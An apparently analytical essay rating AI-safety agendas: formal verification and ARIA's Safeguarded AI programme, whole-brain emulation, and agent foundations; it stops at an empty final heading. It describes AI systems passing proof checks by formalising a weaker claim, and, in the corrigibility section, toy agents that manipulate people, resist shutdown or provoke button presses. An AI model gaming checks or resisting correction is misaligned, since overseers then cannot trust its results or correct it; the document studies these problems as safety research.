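Writing proofs, even very long ones, no longer seems to be the main obstacle. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems.

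### Why only the proof gets fast feedback

A proof checker gives about as good feedback as a research program could hope for. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the steps before it, and it gives the same result no matter who runs it. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the AI tries again. The checker is a small program that experts can examine closely. David Dalrymple, the framework's lead author, adds in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that this kind of test is much harder for an AI to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

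None of this feedback tests whether the specification or the world model is correct. The checker takes both as given, so an AI that can't prove the right claim may still pass the check by proving a slightly different one.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a benchmark example in which an AI system had to translate a deliberately false step into formal language, "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51." (The right answer is 45.) The system's translation restricted x to whole numbers. No whole number makes 3^x equal 5, and logicians count any claim about an impossible case as true, so the false step became provable.

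The same thing happens with larger systems. When researchers asked Claude to describe how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it returned essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Across leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real code. In another study, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics. Using a second AI as a judge helps only partly. In a third study, AI judges missed a quarter of the bad specifications.

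Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have a commercial reason to stress the need for experts. But Ammann makes much the same point from the funder's side. She expects that as proofs become easy to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit.

People can check a model of software fairly quickly. They can compare the model with the real program on the same inputs, or skip the model and prove things about the compiled code directly, as Anthropic and Leip did. To check a model of the physical world, they have to wait for the relevant events to happen. Britain lost two large power stations together and had to cut customers off in 2008, and this didn't happen again until 2019. An engineer testing how well a grid model handles that situation would have had one real test in eleven years.

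### How ARIA changed course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the largest public test of the agenda. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million over four years under Dalrymple's direction. The aim was to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would use world models and proofs to keep other AI systems within agreed limits, for example when balancing an electricity grid.

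ARIA had set aside £18 million of this for a single nonprofit that would develop the machine learning. It had already offered up to five teams 3.5 months of funding to write full proposals when it cancelled the funding call in November 2025. Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities he wanted to pay for would probably arrive anyway. He told colleagues that he would probably reject every team. The agency's technology chief asked why they didn't stop, and the chief executive agreed to cancel.

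Ammann, who had been the program's technical specialist, then took over as director and published a new plan in May 2026. The plan and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's current page, differ from the original in several ways:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | A gatekeeper that keeps other AI systems within proven limits | Open-source tools that let AI agents model and verify critical systems |
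| First applications | Energy, clinical trials, telecommunications | Cybersecurity |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one new team | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Wider effect | Agreement that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers | A society that can better withstand attacks and failures |

Ammann gives a plain reason for the last change, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

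This was good leadership in several respects. Dalrymple had the authority to stop a funding call he had designed himself, and he used it before the program paid out its main funding. General-purpose models were producing proofs on a huge scale within a year, which supports his forecast about proof-writing. There is much less evidence that they can build trustworthy world models, which the original plan also needed. The new director already knew the program, so the handover probably caused little disruption.

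Working on cybersecurity also gives the program better feedback. Funded teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each verified system. Under the original plan, a team might have waited years for permission to connect anything to a real grid.

But ARIA narrowed the original aim rather than meeting it, and dropped the part most directly about controlling powerful AI. A verified firewall, which Dalrymple suggested as a first demonstration, would protect a water plant from hackers, including ones who use AI, but it wouldn't show whether an AI system is safe to put in charge of the plant. The tools do cover a wider range of uses than before, including hardware and scientific models, and Ammann still intends to move on to physical systems.

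ARIA announced the change and gave its reasons, but the new test is easier to pass. Ammann defines success during the program as "credible proof points", meaning demonstrations on systems that matter and the tools behind them. With this much money and AI improving this quickly, any program would probably produce some. A test that named specific systems, and a property to prove about each by the end of 2027, would be easier to fail and therefore more informative.

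The new plan also relies on AI from companies that ARIA doesn't control. Ammann lists it as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A proof checker protects better against an AI that writes bad proofs than against one that leaves something out of the specification it helps write.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics mostly accept that verified software is useful. They doubt that its methods will extend to the dangers that worry people most, such as engineered viruses or an AI that manipulates people. Their main objections are:

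- Proofs apply to symbols. Engineers can estimate how often a bridge or a self-driving car will fail, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.
- Biology and society are too complex to model in the necessary detail. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Predicting what a new virus does to a person could require trillions of more complicated cells over several years.
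- Even a perfect model needs accurate data about the starting conditions, such as the state of a particular human body.
- AI may help with proofs long before it helps with modeling. If only a superhuman AI could build the models, they would arrive too late to make that AI safe.
- A proof about a machine's design doesn't show that the machine in the room matches the design. Someone would have to keep inspecting it.

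Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says proposals that depend on modeling human biology would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. If the plan is to build only verified tools and no generally capable AI, he thinks the tools will lose to the competition.

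Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the complexity objection in three ways. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one. Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. And an AI that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible.

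The first answer is sound, but it can greatly weaken the guarantee. An honest guarantee that an AI has at least a 4% chance of avoiding disaster would be useless to a regulator. The modelers also have to know how uncertain they are, and the grid operator in 2019 presumably didn't expect to be wrong.

The second answer is right about other methods, though people who rely on testing don't usually promise a guarantee. Writing assumptions down is still valuable because it lets outsiders challenge them.

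The third answer is the most interesting and probably the weakest. An attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, and can choose an easily predicted one, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might follow. For example, someone can know that a particular poison kills people without knowing which of a million new molecules are harmless.

Supporters also reply that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, rather than verify the world as it is. They did this with seL4, and they could do it with a grid controller or a machine that makes DNA. This is a good reply where people control the design, but it doesn't help with human bodies or societies, which nobody can redesign to make them easier to verify.

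The history of bridge building partly supports both sides. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4%. So good models can make things far safer than trial and error. But the engineers achieved this with estimates and generous safety margins, which is the modest use of models that the critics recommend.

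Claude's 2026 proofs have weakened one of the objections by showing that AI can transform at least the proving half of the work without being superhuman at everything. None of the proofs required a model of a person or a virus, so they don't affect the dispute over biology and society. On the last objection, Ammann agrees with the critics that outsiders need a reason to believe that a proof concerns the system in front of them, and she is funding work on the problem.

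### The ratings

The ratings for real-world guarantees apply to general-purpose AI in open settings, where the agenda's proponents expect the most serious dangers. A narrow system such as the grid controller would rate better on most features.

| Feature | Verified software and hardware | Real-world guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Goal definition | Strong. A team can state exactly what it will prove, for which inputs and under which assumptions. | Weak. The framework defines the form of the guarantee, but there is no agreed formal definition of harm. |
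| Maturity | Strong. Verified kernels, compilers and libraries exist, and some have survived expert attacks. | Weak. Nobody has an adequate model of human biology or behavior, and informed people dispute whether one is possible. |
| Feedback speed | Strong. The checker responds quickly, and ARIA's attackers test systems in cycles of weeks. | Weak. The proof gets fast feedback, but rare events may take years to expose a bad world model. |
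| Success test | Partial. Anyone can rerun the checker, but people still have to judge the specification. | Weak. Nobody can confirm by observation that a disaster is less likely than once in 10,000 years. |
| Funding durability | Partial. ARIA's program ends in 2027, but companies now have commercial reasons to pay. | Partial. ARIA funds relevant theory until 2027, but its applications money goes to cybersecurity first. |
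| Leadership | Partial. ARIA's directors have real authority, but much of the work happens elsewhere. | Partial. The same directors oversee the theory, but can't make AI companies use a gatekeeper. |

Verified software and hardware is now mostly a delivery program. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) judges that AI has already made verification mainstream, but warns that verified systems can still have bugs. The program's funding rating could rise soon if customers keep paying after the current excitement fades.

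Real-world guarantees are still a discovery program, and under the veto rule the missing world model alone would rule them out as a near-term bet. More proofs about software won't change that. Better evidence would be a verified controller that ran part of a real power grid for several years, particularly if its designers had published their assumptions beforehand and these were then tested in operation.

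## Whole-brain emulation rated on these features

Guaranteed-safe AI requires somebody to write down what counts as harm. Supporters of whole-brain emulation hope to avoid this by copying a brain that already has human values. An emulated person could explain their decisions in ordinary language, and trusted people could run as many copies as the hardware allowed.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches only a brain's outputs. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

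The website for the report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets out what a minimal emulation needs:

- nearly all of the brain's neurons (at least 95%, or 90% in the full report)
- an accurate map of the synapses
- different types of cell
- at least a simple equation for each neuron
- timing fine enough to capture spikes, the brief electrical pulses that most neurons send

A model could meet all of these conditions and still be a poor copy. Making a good one involves five tasks: mapping the wiring, recording activity, working out how each neuron and synapse behaves, running the model, and checking it.

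### Mapping the wiring

Researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice. People then proofread the result, because the software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together.

The first complete map, published in 1986, was of a worm with about 300 neurons and cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at about $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae. In September 2026, the Janelia research campus and its partners published a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map to date according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. It covers 166,700 neurons and took ten years to produce, with 44 person-years of proofreading (新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞*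 (2026)). Proofreading averaged about half an hour per neuron.

The table shows what whole brains would cost at different prices:

| Brain | Neurons | At $100 each | At $10 each | At $1 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | $14 million | $1.4 million | $140,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | $7 billion | $700 million | $70 million |
| Human | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion | $860 billion | $86 billion |

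Schons points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that for a map of a human brain to cost $1 billion, the price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron. The price has halved roughly every five years since 1986. At that pace, getting from $100 to one cent would take 13 more halvings, or about 70 years. AI could make the price fall much faster, but $100 is too low a starting point for mammals, whose neurons are larger and have more branches.

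*Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by the British charity Wellcome, recommends a complete map of the mouse brain as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. According to Schons, Wellcome estimated $200–300 million for imaging, with 20 microscopes running for about five years, and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. The proofreading might take 100,000 person-years with 2023 technology. E11 Bio (2024), which develops an alternative method, adds $800 million for tracing by software. On these figures, proofreading accounts for 86 to 95% of the total cost.

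Even this wide range may be too narrow. It assumes that proofreading costs $100 to $300 per neuron, but Schons puts the current cost for rodents at about $1,000, which would bring the total to $70 billion.

Two recent methods could make proofreading much cheaper. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google, reduces proofreading about 80-fold, which would lower Wellcome's estimate from $7–21 billion to roughly $90–260 million. E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of proteins so that software can tell neighboring neurons apart. In a pilot on about a hundredth of a cubic millimeter of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

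A mouse brain is about 450 cubic millimeters, and the largest piece densely mapped so far is one cubic millimeter. That piece contains about 120,000 neurons, and by January 2025 people had proofread about 1,700 of their axons, the long fibers that carry signals to other cells. So the low prices given for mapping a whole mouse brain are still forecasts.

Mapping has a clear success test. Two people can trace the same neuron through the same images and compare their results, and anyone who doubts a connection can check the images. Barcodes add a check that doesn't depend on tracing, because two fragments with clearly different barcodes probably belong to different cells. But a correct map can still be incomplete. Electron microscope images show little about which molecules a synapse uses, and researchers often miss gap junctions, the direct electrical links between neurons.

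### Recording activity and working out the rules

A wiring map shows that one neuron connects to another, but not exactly how strong the connection is or how long a signal takes to cross it. To measure these, researchers have to record living brains, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually at the same time. The best recordings cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's neurons. They last minutes or hours and usually sample too slowly to catch single spikes.

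The largest recording of neural activity in a mouse covers about a million neurons, measured twice a second. Recording all 70 million neurons 200 times a second would produce 7,000 times as much data. Microscopes also can't see individual cells more than about 1.5 millimeters deep, because brain tissue scatters light. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect anyone to record a whole mammalian brain in this detail in the foreseeable future.

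For mice and people, researchers would have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules. They can't yet do this reliably even in the worm. In one experiment, scientists used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring map, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with.

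Zanichelli and colleagues therefore see data, not computing power, as the main limit. They describe a study in which neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict roughly the next 14 seconds of activity. Predicting two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Running the model is easier. Schons estimates that a gaming computer can run a simple model of a fly brain, while a mouse brain would need about 20 GPUs (the chips used for AI) and a human brain about 20,000. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took them ten hours. But they had estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, so the simulation was mainly a test of the computers.

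### What the fly models reproduce

The best-known fly model, which Philip Shiu and his colleagues published in 2024, uses the real wiring of over 127,000 neurons and the same simple equation for each one. They fitted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors made a feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

They then used the model to predict which other neurons would respond to different tastes or to a touch on the antennae, and which neurons a fly needs for feeding and grooming. To test the predictions, they recorded real flies and switched the same neurons on or off. The model was right in 91% of 164 cases.

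This is a remarkable result for a model with one fitted number, and switching neurons on and off is a much stronger test than comparing videos. But the result covers two circuits that biologists already knew fairly well. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated. The model also has no gap junctions and almost none of the chemical signals that change a fly's mood or alertness, and it can't learn.

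In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected this kind of model to a simulated body. The virtual fly flaps its wings but doesn't fly. Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), claimed "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. Shiu's study reported the same percentage, but for predictions about neurons in two circuits, not the behavior of a whole simulated fly. (Shiu owns shares in Eon and is an author of the 2025 report.) Andregg told Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that his team couldn't trace the actual motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body, so it linked brain signals to movements based on what was known about them.

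Two weeks later, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) reported in a preprint, *The digital sphinx*, that they had connected the wiring map of a worm to the body of a fly (covered in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). They trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the result walked like a real fly. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the training. Realistic movement is therefore weak evidence for a brain model whenever a trained network sits between the brain and the body.

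The fly map of September 2026 includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between brain and body, so modelers now have less to guess. Within days, people had posted videos of fly brains playing computer games. A graduate student working with GPT-6 Astra needed only two days to put one in Minecraft. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind these demonstrations and concluded that most don't show a full loop from sensing to moving. The fly in the Beat Saber demonstration had learned a single music track and made little use of its vision.

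### What the mouse models reproduce

No model covers a whole mouse brain with realistic wiring. One of the most detailed, from the Allen Institute in 2020, represents about 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex, a third of one percent of the brain. Its builders estimated the connections from many experiments because they had no complete map. They simulated the model's response to moving stripes, then compared how often its neurons fired, and which directions they responded to most strongly, with recordings from real mice. Independent experiments later confirmed some of its predictions about the wiring. But another study found that the pattern of electrical currents in the model didn't match real recordings, and researchers had to adjust the connections.

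A 2025 model trained on 900 minutes of recordings from mice predicts how neurons in the visual cortex respond to videos that weren't in its training data. It contains no map of real synapses, so by the 2025 report's definition it is a simulation rather than an emulation.

### Why nobody can say whether an emulation is faithful

The sphinx walked well with the wrong brain, so we can't tell from behavior alone whether an emulation is accurate. Predicting neural activity isn't enough either. An artificial network can predict it without the right wiring, and a model with the right wiring can produce the right activity with the wrong settings because its errors can cancel out.

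Interventions are a better test. Researchers can silence a neuron in the model that played no part in fitting it, predict the effect, and then silence the same neuron in a living animal. This works in worms and flies, but silencing people's neurons one at a time just to check a model would be unethical.

Researchers have not agreed on how many such predictions have to be right, or which ones matter. A model that predicts feeding correctly may be good enough for studying appetite. For AI safety, the emulation would have to make the same moral choices as a person, perhaps for years, in situations no person has faced. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded to Eon's claim by calling for agreed success criteria. The Human Brain Project never had such criteria for its simulated brain.

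Without such a test, it is also hard to decide what data to collect. In 2013 the neuroscientists Eve Marder and Cori Bargmann asked what information a model would need beyond the wiring (The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*). Zanichelli and colleagues still list this question as unresolved.

The five tasks are at very different stages, and the gaps widen with the size of the brain:

| Task | Worm, fly or zebrafish larva | Mouse | Human |
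|---|---|---|---|
| Map the wiring | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Record activity | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| Work out how neurons and synapses behave | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| Run the model | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Check the model | Partial | Weak | Weak |

### A small field with no director

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. No program director can decide that the field has enough maps and should spend its next $50 million on recordings. Laboratories choose their own animals and data formats, so the people building a model often have to combine measurements that were not designed to be combined.

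Mapping has the most secure funding because other neuroscientists want the maps too. The NIH began a $150 million mapping program in 2023, with 11 projects over five years. The best-known project, a $33 million Harvard-led attempt to map 10 cubic millimeters of mouse brain, seems to have lost NIH support when the agency's priorities changed in early 2025, though the work appears to be continuing. *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (The Transmitter, October 2026) describes a new project under Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fly map. These projects are useful, but none of them funds the building of an emulation.

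The best way to organize the work depends on the task. Mapping a mouse brain is repetitive and its parts have to fit together, so it suits a central team. Wellcome expects only a handful of centers to do the imaging, while many more groups could share the later software work. Zanichelli and colleagues want focused research organizations and startups to take on more of the large projects. This makes sense for maps and recordings, but nobody knows which biological details matter, so several independent groups should work on that question.

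### Would emulations arrive in time to make AI safer?

Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a fly or zebrafish larva in three to eight years for about $100 million. If that works, he expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. His cost for the human emulation also looks low, since he estimates elsewhere in the essay that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion.

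The Allen Institute, where one of the report's authors works, also estimated in May 2026 that a human emulation was a few decades away. These forecasts come from people who want the field to grow, so they are unlikely to be too pessimistic.

If these dates are right, emulation will come too late to help unless very capable AI is decades away or governments agree to hold it back. AI could speed up the work, and it already does much of the tracing. But Schons doubts that it can speed up the whole process as much as it has the tracing, because chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be prepared and imaged. An AI capable enough to overcome those limits might itself be the danger that emulation was meant to prevent.

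Emulations would have other problems even if they arrived in time. Schons expects the first ones to combine data from many brains, so they wouldn't be copies of a particular trusted person. Small chemical changes, such as those from a drug or a lack of sleep, can alter a person's judgment, and if an emulation's rules were slightly wrong, its judgment could be altered in ways nobody has seen before. Emulations would also be expensive to run. At $2 an hour per GPU, a human emulation on 20,000 GPUs would cost $40,000 an hour.

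The best argument for emulation is that people have thousands of years of experience with human minds and very little with artificial ones. Emulation might be a safer way to get more intelligence, but only if the world paused other AI development and the emulation was faithful. That possibility is a reason to keep the option open.

Partial success could even make things worse. The Allen Institute lists more accurate AI that learns more efficiently among the possible benefits of emulation. A company could take a learning rule from a partly understood brain and use it in an AI system that has no human motives. This risk is probably small for now, because the leading AI systems were developed without wiring maps. It would grow if researchers worked out how brains learn from so few examples, which they may well do long before they can copy a person.

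Schons took up whole-brain emulation mainly to reduce the risks from AI. He is now less sure that it would help, given how fast AI is developing, and puts more weight on emulation's value for science and medicine.

### The ratings

| Feature | Wiring maps | Faithful human emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal definition | Strong. A team can name the brain, the resolution and the acceptable error rate. | Partial. A minimal definition exists, but experts disagree about how much biological detail is necessary. |
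| Maturity | Partial. Complete maps exist for worms and flies, but not for any mammal. | Weak. Nobody can reliably infer how neurons behave from their structure. |
| Feedback speed | Partial. Tracing errors show up quickly, but a whole map takes years. | Partial. Experiments on worms and flies are fast, but nobody can run the same ones on people. |
| Success test | Strong. Outsiders can check any connection against the images. | Weak. No agreed test of faithfulness exists. |
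| Funding durability | Partial. Many neuroscientists want the maps, but public funding has been unreliable. | Weak. No funder appears to have committed anything near the necessary amount. |
| Leadership | Partial. Individual mapping projects have clear leaders. | Weak. Nobody directs the five tasks together. |
| Organization | Partial. Central teams exist, but none is yet large enough for a whole mouse. | Weak. The work is scattered and the data often don't fit together. |

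As a safety strategy, emulation rates as weak, because informed people dispute both whether it would arrive in time and whether it would help.

The $100 million that Schons proposes for small brains would be a reasonable research investment. It would show whether wiring and recordings from the same animals are enough to predict how a brain responds to interference. If they aren't enough for a fly, funders would find out before paying for a mouse project.

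## Agent foundations rated on these features

Researchers in agent foundations want to explain minds, whereas an emulation would copy one without explaining it. They look for exact definitions of an agent, a goal, a belief and a decision, so that people designing very capable AI can prove how it will behave. Their product is a theory rather than a machine, and almost none of the data on plants, spacecraft or grants covers theoretical work.

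### What Turing and Shannon had

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that could decide whether any given statement in formal logic is provable. Proving that none exists required a definition of "procedure", which Alan Turing gave in 1936 by simplifying what a clerk does with pencil and paper. His imaginary machine reads one square of a tape at a time and follows a finite table of rules about what to write and where to move.

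Turing's model was simple enough to reason about. In a modern version of his argument, suppose a program H can always determine whether another program will eventually stop. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D then runs forever if the program would stop, and stops if it wouldn't. When D is run on its own text, it stops exactly when H's answer is that it won't, so H would be wrong. H therefore can't exist, and neither can Hilbert's procedure, because it could be used to determine whether any program stops.

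Claude Shannon's puzzle in 1948 was how fast a noisy line can carry messages accurately. Repeating a message reduces errors, but near-perfect accuracy seemed to require endless repetition. If a line flips 11% of the bits, sending each bit three times and taking the majority cuts the error rate to 3.4%, at a third of the speed. Shannon proved that the limit for such a line is

capacity = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

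where p is the share of bits the line flips. At 11%, the capacity is about 0.5. A good enough code can therefore run at just under half speed with as few errors as anyone wants, and no code can do so at a higher speed. Shannon didn't explain how to build practical codes this good, and engineers needed until the 1990s to get close.

Turing and Shannon each started from a puzzle whose solution other people would recognize, and each had a toy model he could work out completely. Their definitions could also have failed. Someone might have found a calculation that a clerk can do by following rules but a Turing machine can't, and Shannon's formula might have been useless for real communication lines.

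A definition can be fruitful without fitting perfectly. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) discusses the attempt to define "feasible" computation as Turing defined computation. Under the usual definition, a problem is feasible if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Computer scientists have built a large theory on this definition, although it counts a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps as feasible, and nobody could run such a method even for n = 10.

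Turing and Shannon are famous because they succeeded, so we can't tell from them how often this approach works. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are knotted whirlpools in the ether. He had a good puzzle, why matter comes in a few stable kinds, and a model that mathematicians could study. His theory of atoms was wrong, though mathematicians still study knots. No study seems to have compared many attempted theories to see which features predict success.

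### Four questions about agents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, according to MIRI's own history. The work centers on four questions:

- Embedded agency: standard theory treats an agent like someone playing a video game, separate from the world they act on. How should an agent reason if it is part of the world, smaller than the world and able to change its own code?
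- Logical uncertainty: how confident should a reasoner be about mathematical claims it hasn't had time to check?
- Decision theory: what does "if I did this" mean for a program whose code already determines what it will do?
- Corrigibility: how can designers build an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off?

An example shows why the question about decisions is hard. A program has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and it takes whichever one it can prove is better. Logicians count "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. If the program is going to take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true, because it never takes the $10. A program that happens to prove this sentence first will take the $5, which makes the sentence true.

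### Logical induction

The agenda's best-known result concerns logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what they already believe. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect reasoner has to be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, but a real one may not have calculated it yet. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed a standard for reasoners with limited time, based on a stock market:

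1. A slow process publishes theorems, with more each day.
2. The reasoner sets a price from $0 to $1 for every mathematical sentence. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 75 cents means 75% confidence.
3. Traders buy and sell at these prices. Each trader is a computer program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.
4. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains don't.
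5. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader can exploit its prices.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5. From then on, its profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit, so the reasoner fails the criterion.

Traders also have to adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. Without this rule, the sentence "my price is below 50 cents" would have no stable price. Below 50 cents the sentence is true and everyone wants to buy, while at 50 cents or more it is false and everyone wants to sell. If orders change smoothly, there is a price at which a trader neither buys nor sells.

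This is also the main idea behind the proof that a computer can meet the criterion. For any single trader, the reasoner can find prices at which that trader makes no trades. Garrabrant and colleagues combine all possible traders into one, taking more into account each day, and choose prices that this combined trader can't exploit.

"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that people wanted from good reasoning about logic. Its method was designed to have only two of these, being computable and being hard to exploit, and the paper proves that ten others follow. For example, if a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, the reasoner learns to expect one of those outputs long before anyone could finish running the program. If the digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. Getting ten properties from two is probably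 the agenda's best evidence that it has found a fruitful definition.

The method lacks three of the five remaining properties. It can't always become certain of a general rule as it sees more of the rule's instances, and no computable method whose beliefs are consistent in the long run can. It also doesn't run efficiently or choose which questions are worth its time. Garrabrant and colleagues leave it unclear how well the method handles the other two, impossible suppositions (such as the program taking the $10) and old evidence for a new theory. Many of the guarantees apply only in the long run, with poor limits on how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

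### The shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a toy version of the problem of correcting an AI. An agent acts once, people either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent does whatever gives it the highest expected utility, a number that measures how well an outcome serves its goals. The task is to write a utility function that meets five requirements:

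- The agent shuts down if people press the button.
- It doesn't try to prevent them from pressing it.
- It doesn't try to get them to press it.
- Any machine or successor it builds also obeys the button.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The simplest proposal gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 100 and people will press the button half the time. For a cost of 1, paid out of its normal utility, the agent can manipulate people so that the chance becomes 10% or 90%:

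| Reward for shutting down | Leave people alone | Make pressing unlikely | Make pressing likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 89.1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| 200 | 150 | 109.1 | 189.9 |

If the reward for being shut down is too low, the agent stops people from pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent provokes them into pressing it, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of 100 works only because normal operation is also worth 100. If the agent won a lottery, continuing to operate would be worth more than 100, and the agent would have a reason to resist shutdown.

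Another proposal, utility indifference, adjusts the reward automatically. When people press the button, the agent gets its shutdown utility plus a correction:

correction = expected normal utility if nobody presses − expected shutdown utility if somebody does

The agent now expects the same total utility whether or not people press the shutdown button, so it won't give up anything to change the odds of a press. It shuts down when they press the button, but until then it acts exactly as if nobody ever will, which causes two failures.

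The agent has no reason to make its creations obey the shutdown button. If it is writing software for construction machines, it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make them stop on command, because the correction restores any utility it would lose if they kept running during a shutdown.

The agent also has a reason to press the button when it gets bad news. Suppose its normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. Its expected normal utility, given that the button isn't pressed, is then 10, so it builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach the button might instead commit to doing damage after bad news, so that people would press the button.

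Adding penalties for manipulation doesn't work well either, because the agent would then look for kinds of manipulation that the penalties don't cover.

Soares and colleagues thought a better account of what "if" means might stop the agent from managing the news, so this problem would partly belong to decision theory. They considered the construction machines harder to fix because the requirements conflict. An agent that spends any effort on keeping its creations obedient is no longer pursuing only its normal goal, and nobody had specified how much effort it should spend. It is also unclear what "shut down" means for an agent that is partway through putting up a building.

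### Later proposals

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), the philosopher Goldstein proposes giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down. If it escaped control and reached its own off-button, it would press the button rather than harm anyone. The 2015 paper implies that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, an objection Goldstein considers less serious than it sounds.

A more recent approach separates the agent's safety goals from its performance goal and gives safety priority. One of its proofs shows that no general method can decide whether a hacked agent is still safe, although this can be checked over a limited number of steps. Giving safety priority resolves the conflict between the requirements by stipulation, but somebody still has to define the safety goals correctly.

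Other groups work on how an AI represents the world. In 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell studied two agents that make the same predictions but may use different concepts. They proved that, under certain conditions, one agent can be sure its concept can be translated into the other's terms. The temperature of a gas is a rough example of a concept that meets these conditions. Anyone can estimate it from any large enough part of the gas, and once they know it, they can learn almost nothing more about one part by measuring another. It is an open question whether human concepts such as "harm" also meet the conditions. If they do, people would have a better chance of finding them inside an AI.

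The field is small. In 2025 its researchers produced at least ten papers or posts on agent foundations in the narrow sense, ten on natural concepts of this kind, and six on a separate attempt at a mathematical theory of learning agents.

### The institute's verdict

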